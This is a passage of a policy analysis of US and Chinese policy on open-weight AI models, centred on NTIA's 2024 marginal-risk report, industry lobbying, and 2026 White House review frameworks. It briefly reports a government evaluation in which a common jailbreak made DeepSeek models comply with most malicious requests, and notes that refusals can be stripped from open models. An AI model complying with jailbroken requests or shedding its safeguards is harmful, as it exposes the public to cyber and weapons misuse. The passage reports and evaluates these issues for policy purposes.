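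Cyber capabilities are the most serious example. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Its abilities were comparable to those of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Withholding Mythos Preview's weights had not kept a comparable ability from the public for long. Five months still helps people repairing vulnerable software, so an export control might be worthwhile for an American model well ahead of every open rival. For less capable models, it would heavily burden American developers while denying an adversary very little.

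### The industry letter and Beijing's draft controls

By mid-2026 the debate in Washington had shifted from restricting the models Americans publish to restricting the ones they download. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Four days later, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Without mentioning China, they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) questioned whether the companies were sincere.

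The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. That list is hard to reconcile with AFTF's claim that large firms use safety fears to shut out competitors. Many signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on other people's models, and would profit from free weights. DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, also signed. The signatories concede more than AFTF does, acknowledging that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is a reason to give defenders access, which a developer could also do privately, but not necessarily a reason to give everyone else the weights.

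The White House framework that followed was a voluntary scheme for cooperation before release. It explicitly did not restrict open models once they were released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

China went further towards treating publication as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, as American law does, and does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs. New open-source releases would get simplified licensing. In *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described this as automatic approval in most cases. It said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under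 the interim rules and released models openly. The draft's technical thresholds include training with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the AI Diffusion rule.

AFTF had warned in 2025 against restricting American open models "while other countries suffer no such impediments". Chinese developers would now face a light impediment, an automatic licence. It would delay releases very little, but Beijing could tighten the procedure later. In July, Chinese authorities had reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. If they limited it, American companies could keep the Qwen files they already have but might not get the next version.

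## How NTIA's July 2024 report treated these views

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted "at this time" but prepare to restrict them if the evidence changed. The agency neither endorsed AFTF's principles nor rejected all of the group's conclusions. Much of its reasoning follows from a strict definition of the risks that could justify a restriction.

### Marginal risk in three parts

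NTIA counted a risk of open weights as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the definition in Executive Order 14110.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already in circulation, because nobody can recall the existing ones.

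The same conditions apply to benefits. The aim was to avoid holding open models to a stricter standard than equally risky alternatives. Most commenters who discussed the idea supported it. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is the report's clearest case of added risk. NTIA concluded that open models had increased the risk over both closed models and older technology. A company that runs a closed image model can block prompts, while someone with a copy of an open model needs only a set of images to fine-tune it. Synthetic material used to be mostly unrealistic, and a convincing fake of a real person took skill and a lot of time. NTIA also thought the volume of material could overwhelm platforms' moderators and the police.

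But this finding does not fully meet the agency's own test, because the harm came from image models that were below the order's minimum size and already in circulation. The clearest evidence of added risk therefore gave little support to the restriction the agency was considering.

NTIA found the evidence on biological weapons unclear. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help than information already on the internet, though in an endnote it cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a counterpoint. The agency repeatedly cited a 2024 RAND study in which teams that planned biological attacks with a language model did not produce measurably more viable plans than teams without one.

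Nobody had measured how much easier it would be to retrain an open model for this purpose than to jailbreak a closed one. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But NTIA thought future models might add risk if they reasoned better over many steps or learned from confidential biological data.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools such as Evo could help someone develop a weapon. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans but are not known to cause disease. The episode shows how quickly others can extend a model beyond what its developer intended.

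NTIA's statement about current models was soon out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic's decision did not show that open weights had added any risk, since Claude Opus 4 is a closed model, but it was the kind of early warning that NTIA wanted the government to look for.

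NTIA also recognised a problem with its third condition. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence for restricting a model may come too late for restriction to work. A government that waits for proof will therefore tend to leave weights unrestricted, whatever the risk. This tendency favours AFTF's position and is the main weakness of the test.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

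NTIA compared three policies. The government could restrict open weights, monitor them and prepare to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

Restrictions could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, compulsory staged release, or a requirement for official approval. NTIA accepted that limits on models trained on biological data might make weapons harder to design, and that limits on advanced models might slow rival countries. But restrictions would reduce outside scrutiny and hold back safety research. Investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules, whose developers could publish similar models anyway. The agency expected narrow restrictions to do less of this damage than broad ones.

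AFTF's position was nearest to the option of accepting or promoting openness. Accepting openness could mean leaving the market alone, while promoting it could involve subsidies or government purchasing. NTIA thought that minimal intervention would burden developers least, and that openness would help small businesses and might bring some AI research back to universities. NTIA's main objection to this option was that the government would find it harder to understand new risks or develop ways to reduce them.

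NTIA chose monitoring because it would preserve the benefits of open models while the government gained expertise. It acknowledged that monitoring would cost public money, burden small companies and possibly expose trade secrets, and that it might not reduce the risks much if done badly. The government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so the recommendation depended on officials building that capacity in time.

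The agency also adopted part of the case for promoting open models. It suggested subsidising them and singled out the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers computing power and data.

### Collecting and evaluating the evidence

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it. To collect evidence, the government would standardise tests, support research and encourage audits of certain closed models, requiring audits where it had the authority. The audits would focus on closed models because the best of them were ahead of open ones, so a dangerous ability would probably appear in them earlier. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers published the weights.

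For each risk, officials would choose warning signs and set thresholds at which they would consider intervening. In an appendix's example about weapons, officials would ask who could make a weapon with a model's help, from an average adult to someone with a specialised doctorate, and how easily that person could get the materials. A grid lists possible responses for each of the 16 combinations.

A grid in NTIA's report sets out possible government responses for 16 combinations of the expertise needed to make a weapon with a model's help and the availability of the materials. For example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the combinations, but in nine of those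 officials could restrict materials instead. It is the only response listed in the other two, where the law already regulates the materials heavily and an average adult or a hobbyist could still make the weapon. NTIA meant the grid as an illustration, but it is more specific than anything in AFTF's writing about when a government should leave a model alone.

Officials would evaluate the evidence by considering a model's training data, measured abilities, number of users and several other factors, as well as its size. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. Limits on release work best during that period.

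Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI, an AI company, estimated six months to a year for OpenAI's models. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said open developers had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate.

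By 2026, the time open-weight models took to match closed ones may have become too short for this procedure. NTIA's report came out nine months after the executive order and did not contain a rule. Zhipu's open-weight model matched the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview within about five months. One pair of models does not establish an average, but a government that wanted to act within five months would need its thresholds and legal powers in place before the closed model appeared.

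### The powers kept in reserve

NTIA advised the government to consider intervening if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The government could then require licences before release, limit public use of a model to the developer's servers, or order platforms not to host restricted weights. At the extreme, it could bar all public access to a model, including through an API. The agency said such measures should require significant evidence because of the burden they would impose.

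The report was vague about the legal basis. NTIA suggested that existing law might be enough and gave the Export Administration Act as an example, although Congress had repealed most of that act in 2018 and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act. NTIA said it had not considered legal authority in detail. It also did not set a threshold for any actual risk. AFTF had reason to dislike the list of powers, but the report did not give any agency a new power.

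### AFTF's requests and the outcome

The comparison below again relies on AFTF's 2024 manifesto and March 2025 submission. The submission came eight months after NTIA's report, so NTIA could not have been replying to the requests in it.

| AFTF's position | NTIA's position in July 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No licensing of AI (2024) | No licences at present, but pre-release licensing remains possible | Accepted for now |
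| No restrictions on releasing open models (2025) | No restrictions "at this time" | Accepted for now |
| Export controls that do not damage American interests (2025) | No controls on open weights at present, but export law remains available | Accepted for now |
| Public funding for open models (2025) | Subsidies could support them | Accepted |
| Punish misuse and leave the tool alone (2024 and 2025) | Measures against misuse often work best, but limits on models may become necessary | Accepted in part |
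| AI is comparable to speech (2024, in passing) | Courts would have to decide which limits on weights affect expression | Recorded without a ruling |
| The law should never penalise the distribution of AI systems (2025) | The evidence does not show that restrictions will never be appropriate | Rejected |
| Federal law should override state liability rules for AI (2025) | No recommendation | Not addressed |

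The table makes the two sides look closer than they were. AFTF objects to restrictions in principle, while NTIA objected to them on the evidence available in 2024 and expected that evidence to change. In its 2025 submission, AFTF criticised people who "always seek to claim that this time, things are different". It gave the example of Japan, which largely renounced Western technology in 1603 and was unprepared when an American naval expedition arrived in 1853. But renouncing a whole civilisation's technology for 250 years is a poor comparison for delaying the release of one model. The example is an argument against a general ban on AI, which NTIA did not propose.

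NTIA recorded the disagreement among commenters and legal scholars about free speech. The Abundance Institute argued that people who publish weights have a protected interest in doing so. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in an article NTIA cites, denied that there is any general First Amendment right to distribute them. The agency left the question to the courts, but suggested in an endnote that a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

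None of the report's 286 endnotes cites AFTF, and many better-known organisations had made similar arguments, so the points of agreement are not evidence that the group influenced NTIA. According to NTIA, GitHub wrote that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions", which is close to the agency's own conclusion. Databricks, an AI and data company, wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". The Center for Data Innovation asked for an evidence-based approach and wanted American officials to defend open models abroad.

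The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, had asked for regulation based on independent research into marginal risk, according to the Open Source Initiative. The AI Alliance later praised the report's central recommendation. So many others made similar arguments that NTIA would probably have reached the same conclusion without AFTF's comment.

### Federal policy after the report

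The report was only advice, so there was no NTIA rule on open weights to repeal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. But the revocation did weaken monitoring, because it removed section 4.2(a) of the order, which provided for developers of certain powerful models to give the government their safety test results. NTIA had described that section as a significant step towards better evidence.

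The White House took up open models again in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), for which AFTF had made its March submission. The plan left developers to decide how to release their models and said the government should create "a supportive environment" for open ones. It recommended giving startups and academics better access to computing power, and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. This was closer to AFTF's position than NTIA's 2024 report had been. But about 10,000 people and organisations had sent comments on the plan, so the resemblance is again weak evidence of influence. The plan also called for federal testing of frontier models for national security risks.

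Federal testing continued after the order was revoked. The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result is useful to a business choosing a model, but it is weak evidence about marginal risk, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals from any open model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI also tested.

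President Trump signed another AI order in early June 2026, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026). The order allows the government to obtain access to certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of American press reports. On 4 August the White House showed leading companies a framework for these reviews. Under it, the White House asked developers of closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities to submit them voluntarily. American open-weight models were exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

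Testing closed models first fits NTIA's plan to use them as a warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But NTIA wanted the government to publish test results where possible, and the White House did not intend to publish even the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) called the scheme "de facto" licensing and noted that its coverage of models was unclear. If that description is right, the administration has moved towards the licensing that AFTF opposes while exempting the open models it most wants to protect.

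The exemption may not last. Xinhua reported that open-weight models might still face review if their abilities improved sharply. A review after release would be too late to contain a dangerous model, though it could influence the developer's next one.

The administration has been less consistent about promoting open models than about leaving them unrestricted. In August 2026 the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

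Congress could still choose a different policy. In early December, the Business Software Alliance was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). It argued that the models benefit businesses across the economy, partly by lowering costs. In 2024, the group had advised NTIA to consider specific policies only as the marginal risks became better understood.
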